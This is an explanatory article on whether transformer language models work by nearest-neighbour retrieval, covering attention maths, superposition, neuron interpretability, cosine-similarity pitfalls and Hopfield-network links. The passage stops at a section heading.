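# Do Transformers Work by Nearest-Neighbour Retrieval? Similarity Search as an Account of What Happens Inside Language Models

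## What the claim says, and how a transformer handles vectors

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It turns text into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. At many steps it takes the dot product of two vectors, multiplying their entries pairwise and adding the results to get a single number. Search software that ranks documents or images by similarity does much the same. This resemblance has led to a popular account of language models as nearest-neighbour retrieval, in which the model compares the current input with stored items, finds the closest matches, and passes on whatever is associated with them.

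Engineers who design hardware and compression schemes for transformers state the claim most directly. Attention is the step in which a transformer moves information from one word to another. *End-to-End Transformer Acceleration Through Processing-in-Memory Architectures* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as fundamentally a "nearest-neighbor retrieval operation". *LOOKAT* (Karmore, 2026) says that the scoring step of attention is "exactly what a vector database does". A vector database is software that stores vectors and returns the ones most similar to a query. *Retrieval from Within* (2026) treats retrieval as an intrinsic capability of attention-based models.

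Chris Hay's software project *LARQL* applies the idea to a model's weights, the numbers set during training. It rearranges them into a searchable index, under the slogan "The model IS the database". Hay presented the idea in an April 2026 video, which a programming-forum thread, *Neuro symbolic reasoning on a AI laptop*, lists as "LLMs Are Databases - So Query Them". His database contains what the network learned before it received any prompt, whereas Karmore's contains the text of the current prompt.

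### From tokens to predictions

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then takes a starting vector for each token from an embedding table. The token's number determines which row to use, so this step involves no comparison. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the later steps as reading from and writing to the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A position's vector at a given layer is its representation there. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 2,880 dimensions for the residual stream of both models. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

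Two kinds of component write to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions. MLP layers (the name stands for multi-layer perceptron) act on each position separately. In the original transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built for translation, an MLP layer turns a representation x into

max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The layer takes the dot product of x with each of 2,048 learned vectors, adds a constant to each result, and sets the negative ones to zero. It then uses the resulting numbers as weights in a sum of 2,048 other learned vectors.

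In the output step, after the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final representation with a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these dot products into probabilities for the next token. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, in which a token's starting vector goes straight to the output step. At best, such a model reproduces how often one token follows another, so "Obama" gets a high score after "Barack". The starting vector for "Barack" and the output vector for "Obama" have a large dot product because the words occur in sequence, whether or not their meanings are alike.

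### The attention formula

Each attention head makes three vectors from the representations by multiplying them with learned matrices. The query stands for what a position looks for, the key for what a position is matched on, and the value for what it passes on. Take the query q of the current token, and the keys k₁ to kₙ and values v₁ to vₙ of all tokens up to and including it. The head computes the dot product of q with every key and divides each by √d, where d is the number of dimensions in a key. These are the attention scores. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the head outputs the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

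Attention(q) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / [exp(q·k₁/√d) + … + exp(q·kₙ/√d)]

The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to one. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d to keep the scores from growing too large. If the entries of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so at 64 dimensions unscaled scores of 8 or −8 would be ordinary. At scores that large, the softmax hardly responds to small changes, and the network learns slowly.

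A model runs many attention heads in parallel. The original transformer had eight per layer, and each gpt-oss layer has 64 query heads, which share eight sets of keys and values. If attention is a search, each head runs a separate search in a small space (64 dimensions in both models). Elhage and colleagues add that queries and keys determine which tokens a head reads from, while values separately determine what it moves. A head could in principle match on grammatical role and pass on whether the noun is plural, whereas an image search returns the image it matched.

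### Search, similarity and lookup

A lookup fetches a stored item by its exact address, without comparing similarity. Ordinary computer memory works this way. *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond* (Manea, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with memory chips that compare a query against all stored keys at once and report an exact or closest match. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) compares a conventional database, which returns the value whose key equals the query, with attention, which returns a mixture of all the values, weighted by similarity.

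Nearest-neighbour search finds the stored vector or vectors closest to a query under a stated distance, usually straight-line distance. Maximum inner product search finds those with the largest dot product (also called the inner product) with the query. This search picks out the keys with the most attention weight, as Zharkov, Padaki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention via Black-Box Vector Search*. A third measure, cosine similarity, is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them.

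People often treat these measures as interchangeable. One identity shows when they are:

|q − k|² = |q|² + |k|² − 2q·k

For a given query, |q|² is the same for every key. If all keys have the same length, |k|² is the same too, so a smaller distance always means a larger dot product. If two keys differ in length, distance and dot product will rank them differently for at least one query, because length adds to a key's distance and can also add to its dot product.

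Two keys in two dimensions are enough to see this. Let the query be q = (1, 0).

| | k₁ = (1, 0) | k₂ = (3, 3) | Favoured key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from q | 0 | 3.61 | k₁ |
| Cosine similarity with q | 1 | 0.71 | k₁ |
| Dot product with q | 1 | 3 | k₂ |
| Attention score (dot product divided by √2) | 0.71 | 2.12 | k₂ |
| Attention weight | 20% | 80% | k₂ |

The first key is identical to the query, so nearest-neighbour search and an exact-match database lookup would both return it. But attention puts about 80% of its weight on the other key, which points 45 degrees away from the query but is more than four times as long.

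A model can avoid the disagreement between dot product and distance by keeping all its keys the same length. With both keys shortened to length one, k₁ gets the larger weight, though only 55%. Some current models do something close to this. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean language model with 688 billion parameters, describes normalising queries and keys before the model computes its scores. The developers did this to keep training stable, but it also makes the two measures agree more closely, unless a learned rescaling afterwards lets the lengths vary again.

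Any maximum inner product search can also be turned into a nearest-neighbour search by adding one dimension. Let M be the length of the longest key. Each key k gets an extra entry, √(M² − |k|²), and the query gets a zero in that place. All keys then have length M and the dot products are unchanged, so the key with the largest dot product is now the nearest to the query. (In the example, the squared distances change from 0 and 13 to 17 and 13.) However, "near" no longer means "alike" in any ordinary sense, since a key that was an exact copy of the original query may not be the nearest.

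*Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing* (Mazaré, Szilvasy and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta that applies vector search to attention, lists ways in which attention differs from the usual search problem. One is that attention uses inner products. Another is that queries and keys are computed differently and so lie in different spaces. In a typical image search, the same program encodes the query image and the stored images, so a picture is its own nearest neighbour. In attention, a token's query may not score well against that same token's key. The last difference is that attention has no cut-off between relevant and irrelevant results, only softer or harder weighting.

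### From averaging to a single winner

How soft the weighting is depends on the size of the scores. If k₁ carries the value 0 and k₂ the value 10, the head outputs about 8.0, a number that neither position stored. Multiplying both scores by a sharpness β before the softmax changes the weighting. At β = 0.1, k₂ gets 54% of the weight and the output is 5.4, close to a plain average. At β = 2 it gets 94%, and at β = 5 it gets 99.9%, which gives an output of 9.99. The head has then in effect picked k₂, the key with the largest dot product, and further sharpening will not make it pick k₁, the nearest neighbour.

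*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) gives an extreme example of this. Its networks multiply the scores by 9,999, and their keys are strings of binary digits, so the dot product counts matching digits. Nearly all the attention weight goes to the best match, which makes attention an exact lookup. But the builders set the networks' parameters by hand. A trained language model has no such multiplier built in, and its heads can be sharp or diffuse depending on what they learned. A head can become sharper by producing longer queries, since doubling q doubles every score.

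Karmore claims that attention differs from a vector database only in using a softmax where the database returns the top few results, and that both depend on the ranking of the dot products, not their exact values. The second claim is wrong for attention, because every setting of β above gives the same ranking, while the largest weight ranges from 54% to 99.9%. Karmore's own measurements on the first attention layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, also count against it. Compressing the keys 64-fold largely preserved the ranking of tokens (a rank correlation of 0.96) but changed the attention weights a lot, with a KL divergence of 4.47 from the originals, where identical weights would give zero. The error did limited damage there, since the head's outputs still pointed in nearly the same direction as before (a cosine similarity of 0.957).

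The number of keys also matters. If one key has a score of 5 and a thousand others have a score of 0, a search for the best match returns only the first key. Attention gives that key 13% of the weight and spreads the other 87% over the rest. Zharkov and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an algorithm given a single perfect index for maximum inner product search over n unaltered keys must retrieve on the order of √n/ε of them to guarantee an error of at most ε. The error is measured relative to the length of the longest value vector. For a million tokens and an error of a tenth, the bound is about ten thousand keys. Heads that concentrate their weight on a few tokens need far fewer, so the resemblance to search varies from head to head. The gpt-oss models also differ from search because a learned term in the softmax lets a head give almost no weight to any token, whereas nearest-neighbour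 search always returns something.

### Two places where the neighbours could be

Retrieval needs a store, and a language model has two candidates. The first is the KV cache, which holds the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. As *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and saves a key and a value for each token in every layer. For each new token, it appends another key and value and compares the new query with all the keys so far. Mazaré and colleagues put the cache's size for the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters at 128 kibibytes per token, about ten thousand times the size of the token. A prompt of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up about 13 gigabytes.

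The other candidate is the weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the answer isn't in the prompt, so whatever produces it must come from training.

The cache has separate entries, each with a key, and the architecture compares a query with every key. Nobody disputes this, but people disagree about how to interpret the comparison. The weights have no such list of entries, so anyone who calls them a database has to propose what the entries are, and the proposals differ. *LARQL* uses the learned vectors that an MLP layer multiplies with its input as an index for nearest-neighbour search. One could also propose the training examples themselves. However, a memory need not keep its items in separate slots.

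### Same form, same behaviour or same mechanism

The claim also comes in different strengths. The weakest version is that the transformer's equations can be written in the form of a retrieval system's equations, which is often provable. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) shows it for the modern Hopfield network, a descendant of John Hopfield's 1982 associative memory, which recovers a stored pattern from a damaged or partial copy. If the keys and the values are both the stored patterns, and the sharpness is 1/√d, one step of attention is exactly one update of such a network. The paper also notes that transformers usually learn separate keys and values, contain much besides attention, and pass a vector once through a stack of different layers, whereas a Hopfield network repeats one update until it settles. Form alone also rules out very little, since even a head that weights all tokens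 equally, and so selects none of them, fits the attention formula.

A stronger claim is that the model behaves like a retrieval system, giving the same outputs as nearest-neighbour search over some set of items. Testing this takes experiments, and even matching outputs would not show how the model computes them. For example, a program can classify points on a plane by which of two reference points is nearer. It can measure the distance to each, or it can store only the line midway between them, at right angles to the segment joining them, and check which side a new point falls on. Both methods give the same answer for every input, but the second stores neither reference point, and the line alone isn't enough to recover them.

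The strongest claim is that the model actually holds distinct items, compares the input with them, and uses the closest matches to determine the output. If so, changing one stored item should change the answers that depend on it and leave the others alone. Having the same form as similarity search does not guarantee this, nor does it make the parts interchangeable. Manea and colleagues, who favour the associative-memory reading of attention, acknowledge that existing transformers need some retraining before they can run on hardware built for search by content.

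Four views of language models differ on where the store is and how strong a claim the evidence supports. The first is that attention searches the prompt, with each head comparing its query to the keys in the cache and fetching values from the tokens that match. The second is that the store is in the weights, and the MLP layers use their inputs to look up patterns learned in training. The third is that the neighbours are the training examples, and a trained network's prediction amounts to an average of their known answers, weighted towards the examples most like the input. The fourth is that retrieval is the wrong description, and transformers compute their answers step by step, with dot products as part of the arithmetic.

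## How meaning is packed into vectors, and what similarity between them shows

A search engine usually keeps one vector per item, but a vector inside a transformer has to represent many things at once. The vector at the token "bank" may encode the word's identity, its grammatical role, the language of the text and whether the passage concerns money or rivers. A comparison of two such vectors can therefore measure different things, depending on how the model packs these features together and which of them the comparing component uses.

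### Features as directions

Researchers who study the insides of networks usually start from the hypothesis that each feature is a direction in the vector space. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, an older technique that gives every word one fixed vector. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". In general form, a representation x is a sum:

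x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Each w is a vector of length one whose direction represents a feature. Each a is that feature's strength, and most of these strengths are zero on any given token. A later component reads feature j by taking the dot product of x with wⱼ. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this format suits neural networks because most of their arithmetic is linear, so the next layer can read a feature in a single step.

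If all the directions are at right angles, the reading is exactly aⱼ. But a space of m dimensions can hold only m directions at right angles to one another, and a language model has far more than a few thousand useful features to represent. Superposition fits more features in by letting their directions overlap slightly.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network would learn to do this without prompting. Their toy model compresses a list of feature strengths into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, then tries to recover the list:

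x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero, and b holds a learned constant for each feature. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were active nearly all the time, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never kept more features than it had dimensions.

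With the pentagon arrangement, the network can recover a single active feature but can fail when two are active together. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, while directions two corners apart have a cosine of −0.81. If one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the two far corners read −0.81. Adding a constant of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' readings and the ReLU removes the negative ones, so only the true feature survives. If two features that are two corners apart are both active at strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the constant pushes below zero, while the absent feature between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 and survives. The output then omits both real features and includes one that is absent, so superposition is useful only when such collisions are rare.

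### Noise from shared dimensions

High-dimensional spaces are far roomier than the plane. Llama 3.1 8B, a much-studied open model from Meta, has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in that space averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. When several features are active, the reading of feature j is

wⱼ·x = aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(wᵢ·wⱼ) over the other active features

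The second part is interference. If 50 other features are active at strength 1, their contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number and is typically about √50/64 ≈ 0.11. A feature of strength 1 then reads 1 ± 0.11, and an absent one reads 0 ± 0.11. A neuron that responds only to readings above 0.5 would give a false alarm about three times in a million. With 1,000 active features, the noise rises to 0.49 and the same neuron would give a false alarm 16% of the time. The model is therefore limited mainly by how many features are active together, and much less by how many it can represent in total.

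Training cannot do much better than chance on the average overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, cite a lower bound on the largest overlap among ν unit vectors in m dimensions:

largest |cosine| ≥ √[(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))]

For 100,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, this lower bound is 0.0153, compared with 0.0156 for the typical random pair. The same bound applies to the root-mean-square overlap. A model can still concentrate the overlap in certain pairs, such as features that seldom occur together.

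The toy models did not show how much of this carries over to real networks. Liu and colleagues tested it in the output step, where the features are easiest to list because each token has one learned vector. Across four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the mean squared cosine between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the vectors' dimension, as their account of superposition predicts. This is good evidence for the output vectors, but nobody has a complete list of the features in the middle layers to check.

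Interference also affects the weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies links that exist between features only because both features pass through the same low-dimensional residual stream. It also recalls that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, many links between features went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. So a large dot product between a direction that one component writes and a direction that another reads may be a by-product of packing. Anyone who reads a model's weights as a table of matching entries has to rule this out first.

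### Are single neurons already clean?

No axis of the residual stream is special, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model computes. But the nonlinear step in an MLP layer acts separately on each number, or neuron, which somewhat favours features that line up with neurons. If processing an input does involve looking up items stored in the weights, neurons are the obvious candidates for those items.

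For years, most researchers thought individual neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be interpreted on their own. A well-known example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and superposition seemed to explain why. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn to split a model's representations into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

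Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenged that choice. They looked for the smallest set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that would make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are", with all other neurons held at their average values. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly full performance, and the task needed at least as many autoencoder features. They then traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked out 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 influential ones and sorted the 23 into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the activity of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

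Cammarata made a stronger claim in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. On this account, most apparent muddle comes from neurons that branch out during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and concedes that the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and defines one job.

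Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements from a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLP blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, a second model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages in which the neuron fires from random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated jobs.

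Within weeks, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied with counts of how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if error may rise by at most 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Counts this large make it hard to picture a prediction as the retrieval of a few matching entries. They don't refute Cammarata, since each of those 286,000 neurons could still have a single job. They are also consistent with the figure of 200 neurons for verb agreement, because that experiment tested one choice between two verb forms, with everything else held at its average.

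Part of the disagreement comes from whether researchers look at a neuron's inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

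*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but little of it among MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. The dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B fit this view. Each of its 32 layers has 14,336 MLP neurons, and all of these neurons, about 459,000, write into the same 4,096 dimensions. Even if every neuron had only one function, the directions they write would have to overlap. Neurons with little superposition would make the weights easier to read as a list of entries, but the representations that a model compares would be just as crowded.

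### Circles, spokes and strengths

The hypothesis that every feature is a single direction has exceptions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) counts a feature as multi-dimensional only if no rotation or shift of the space splits it into features that vary independently or that don't occur together. Latitude and longitude fail this test because they can vary independently. Breeds of dog fail it because a token normally has only one breed, and each breed can have its own direction. Using sparse autoencoders, Engels and colleagues found circles in GPT-2 and the open model Mistral 7B on which the days of the week lie in order, and others for the months. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to compute which day or month comes a given number of steps after another. Engels and colleagues therefore revise superposition to describe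 a representation as a sum of vectors from small subspaces that overlap slightly, some of them lines and some planes.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Spokes, not a Ring* that Llama 3.1 8B mostly doesn't use the circle of weekdays as a smooth scale, on which Tuesday evening would be a little further round than Tuesday morning. They moved the representation of a weekday around the circle in equal steps at an early layer and recorded what changed downstream. The model's behaviour changed very little near each of the seven days but shifted quickly between them. Adding clock times to a sentence moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did.

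This somewhat resembles nearest-neighbour search, because the model treats vectors near "Tuesday" much as it treats "Tuesday" itself. But thresholds between the days would have the same effect without any stored "Tuesday" for comparison. The result also shows that the size of a step doesn't reliably predict its effect, since a step that changes little near one day changes a lot halfway to the next.

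A vector's length can matter as much as its direction. Researchers add steering vectors to a model's representations to change its behaviour. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths, one of them a negative tone. The four scaled vectors point in the same direction, so the cosine similarity between any two is 1. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third. Training searched for these vectors on purpose, so a model may never produce them in ordinary use. Hewitt replies that vectors found by averaging or by autoencoders are no more natural, and that trained ones steer better. The experiments show that equal direction doesn't guarantee equal meaning, though they don't show that models ordinarily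 store features this way.

### How cosine similarity can mislead

People often measure how similar two representations are by their cosine. Kawin Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that in the last layer of GPT-2, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine similarity close to 1. The representations all lay in a narrow cone, so a high cosine was almost no evidence that two words had similar meanings.

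A shared component is enough to give unrelated vectors a high cosine similarity. If the same vector of length 10 is added to unrelated vectors of length 1, at right angles to them all, their cosines rise from about 0 to about 100/101, or 0.99, though the differences between the vectors stay the same. Adding the same vector c to every key can change the cosines between keys drastically without changing the attention weights, because every dot product with the query q changes by the same amount, q·c, which the softmax cancels.

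William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel traced much of the problem to individual dimensions in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021). In several transformers of the time, including GPT-2 and BERT, one to three dimensions with very large values dominated the cosine, and these were not the dimensions that mattered most to the models' behaviour. For example, if one entry in a 4,096-entry vector is 100 in every representation and the rest are unrelated numbers of size about 1, that one entry gives two otherwise unrelated vectors a cosine of about 0.71. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rescaling every dimension to the same mean and spread largely corrected the measure. Poor similarity scores had therefore been weak evidence about the quality of the representations.

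Rescaling raises a further difficulty, since somebody has to choose the scale. Harald Steck, Chaitanya Ekanadham and Nathan Kallus proved in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) that in some models training leaves this choice open. They studied linear recommendation systems, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. If one multiplies a dimension by some number in all item vectors and divides it by the same number in all user vectors, every prediction stays the same. The cosines between items do not, as a small example shows:

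| Version | Item A | Item B | User | Predicted scores for A and B | Cosine between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| First dimension of items × 3 | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (0.67, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| Second dimension of items × 3 | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (2, 0.33) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

The three versions make the same recommendations, yet by cosine similarity the two items are unrelated in one, alike in another and nearly opposite in the third. The proof depends on how training penalises large numbers. One common penalty leaves the scale arbitrary, while another fixes it and makes the cosines unique.

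Parts of language models have a freedom similar to that of linear recommenders. Elhage and colleagues note that one can apply a linear transformation to word embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow, which gives an identical model. Unless the transformation is a plain rotation or uniform scaling, it changes the cosines. A basic attention head, without the normalisation that some recent models add, allows the same kind of change to its keys if its queries are adjusted to compensate. The cosine of two keys can therefore vary while the model stays the same, because only an outside observer calculates it, whereas the dot product of a query with a key is part of the model's computation and has a definite value.

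### How many different results a vector search can return

Even where the dot product is the right measure, vectors with a given number of dimensions can't produce every possible set of search results. Suppose that 46 documents have two-dimensional vectors of equal length, so that they lie on a circle, and a search returns the two best matches for a query. Those two are always neighbours on the circle, so only 46 of the 1,035 possible pairs can ever be returned.

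More dimensions allow more combinations of documents to be retrieved as the top results, but any fixed number of dimensions has a limit. Orion Weller, Michael Boratko and colleagues proved this in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025), relating the number of dimensions needed to the pattern of which documents are relevant to which queries. To estimate the limit in practice, they optimised the vectors directly, without encoding any text, and added documents until some pair could no longer be the top two results. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that 512 dimensions stop being enough at about 500,000 documents, and 4,096 dimensions at about 250 million.

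Real embedding models failed at sizes well below the theoretical limit. Weller and colleagues built a test with questions as simple as "Who likes apples?" and documents that list what a person likes. They chose the answers so that nearly every pair among 46 documents was the right answer to some question. With 50,000 documents to search, the single-vector models they tested found fewer than 20% of the right documents in their top 100 results. A traditional search by matching words did far better. Since the models failed below the limit on such simple questions, training must account for part of the failure.

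The limit also applies to an attention head, because a head ranks keys by their dot products with a query. With keys of 64 or 128 dimensions, no single head can pick out every combination of tokens from a long prompt. But a transformer can combine what many heads retrieve across many layers, so the limit on one search doesn't carry over directly to the whole model.

### Close overall, different in the direction read

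Suppose two representations each have 50 active features of strength 1, in almost perpendicular directions. They share 49 of these features, but only the first has the feature for negation in the sentence. Their cosine is about 49/50, or 0.98, so they would be near neighbours in any search over whole vectors. But a neuron that responds to the negation direction receives an input of about 1 from the first and about 0 from the second. If two representations share only the negation feature, their cosine is about 0.02, yet that neuron receives nearly the same input from both.

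Gupta and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and shifted the model's representation of the weekday. A shift along the circle of weekdays, towards the next or previous day, hardly changed the hour the model predicted. A shift of the same length along a direction that separates late times from early ones moved the prediction by one to two hours. A distance measure would treat the two shifted vectors as equally similar to the original, but the part of the model that predicts the hour responded only to the second shift.

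Attention heads select in the same way, on a larger scale. A head in Llama 3.1 8B reduces each 4,096-dimensional representation to a 128-dimensional key, so differences between two tokens along at least 3,968 independent directions have no effect on the key. Another head with a different matrix discards a different part. Two tokens can therefore match closely for one head and be unrelated for another, even though both heads receive the same representations.

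## The view that attention searches the prompt by similarity

People who hold this view read the attention formula literally, as a search that returns the values whose keys best match the query. A head discards most of each representation, but they don't see this as a problem, because the head's learned matrices can keep what matters for its search. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (Dinh, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes attention in one of its experiments as "performing nearest-neighbor search" among keys. The mathematics behind the view is much older than the transformer.

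### A weighted average of neighbours

In 1964 Èlizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed a way to predict a quantity from known examples without first choosing a formula for it. To estimate the rent of a flat, one averages the known rents of other flats and gives the most weight to those most like it:

estimate(x) = [K(x, x₁)y₁ + … + K(x, xₙ)yₙ] / [K(x, x₁) + … + K(x, xₙ)]

Here x is the new flat, x₁ to xₙ are the known flats, and y₁ to yₙ are their rents. K is the kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. If we replace x with a query, the known flats with keys and the rents with values, and choose K(q, k) = exp(q·k/√d), we get the attention formula term by term.

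This kernel is closely related to the bell-shaped Gaussian kernel, which depends only on distance. The identity that links distance to dot product splits it into three factors:

exp(q·k/√d) = exp(|q|²/2√d) × exp(|k|²/2√d) × exp(−|q − k|²/2√d)

The first factor is the same for every key, so it cancels in the average. The second is larger for longer keys, and the third is a Gaussian in the distance between query and key. In the earlier example with keys (1, 0) and (3, 3), the Gaussian factor is about 100 times larger for the first key, but the length factor is about 400 times larger for the second, so the more distant key gets 80% of the weight. If all keys have the same length, the length factor cancels too, and attention is a Gaussian kernel average with a width of 2.8 at 64 dimensions and 3.4 at 128. As queries and keys get longer, the distances between them grow relative to that width,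 and in the limit the nearest key gets all the weight.

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) point out in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* that k-nearest-neighbour classifiers fit the same template, as do support vector machines, which keep only the training examples that determine the boundary between classes. The template therefore covers methods that store different things.

### A memory that moves towards the nearest pattern

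The same authors reached attention by another route. John Hopfield's 1982 network stores its patterns as low points of an energy function and moves downhill to recall one. It holds only about 0.138 patterns per dimension if one tolerates small errors, or some 18 patterns in 128 dimensions. Ramsauer and colleagues gave the network a new energy function:

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log[exp(βx₁·ξ) + … + exp(βx_N·ξ)] + ½|ξ|² + constant

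The stored patterns are x₁ to x_N, β is the sharpness, and ξ is the current state, which starts out as the query. If the patterns all have the same length, one can rewrite the energy in terms of distances:

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log of the average of exp(−β|ξ − xᵢ|²/2)

For large β, this is close to half the squared distance from ξ to the nearest stored pattern, so reducing it moves ξ towards its nearest neighbour.

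The slope of the energy at ξ is ξ − (p₁x₁ + … + p_N x_N), where the p's are the softmax of the scores βxᵢ·ξ. Holding the p's at their current values and setting the slope to zero gives the update:

new ξ = p₁x₁ + … + p_N x_N

This update is attention with the stored patterns as both keys and values. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that repeating the update brings the energy to a stationary value, and that a single update almost reaches the stored pattern if that pattern is well separated from the others.

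What the network returns depends on how far apart the patterns are and how large β is. Take three patterns of length one, A = (1, 0), B = (0.96, 0.28) and C = (−1, 0), and a query equal to A:

| Sharpness β | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36% | 35% | 29% | near the average of everything |
| 5 | 55% | 45% | 0% | average of the cluster A and B |
| 100 | 98% | 2% | 0% | A |

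The number of random patterns that such a network can store grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ramsauer and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound, and *Provably Optimal Memory Capacity for Modern Hopfield Models* (Hu et al., 2024) proved a matching upper bound. In the two settings for which Ramsauer and colleagues give constants, however, their formula guarantees only about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and about 11 in 75.

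For long prompts, a more useful figure is the lead in score that one key needs over all the others. A condition proved in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) implies that a lead of 9.1 is enough to give one key 90% of the weight among 1,000 keys, and 13.7 is enough among 100,000. A prompt a hundred times as long therefore requires only 4.6 more points, which a head can supply by somewhat increasing the norms of its query and key vectors. This helps to explain how a softmax that gives some weight to every token can still put most of it on one token in a long document.

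Ramsauer and colleagues looked for the three regimes in BERT, a transformer that reads a whole passage at once and fills in missing words. For each head, they counted the fewest tokens that together receive 90% of the attention weight. In the lowest layers, many heads needed more than half of the tokens. In the middle layers, heads that needed at most 1/32 of the tokens (16 in a 512-token passage) were common. Most heads in the last layers needed 16 to 64 tokens. During the training of a smaller BERT, many middle-layer heads began to concentrate their attention on a few tokens after 9,000 to 10,000 steps, around the time the model's error dropped sharply.

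These measurements support the view for some heads and count against it for others. Ramsauer and colleagues suggest replacing the broadest heads with fixed averages that depend only on position, which would involve no search. The counts also measure only how widely a head spreads its weight, so a sharp head could have selected its 16 tokens for their position or another reason unrelated to similarity.

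### Memories spread over many cells

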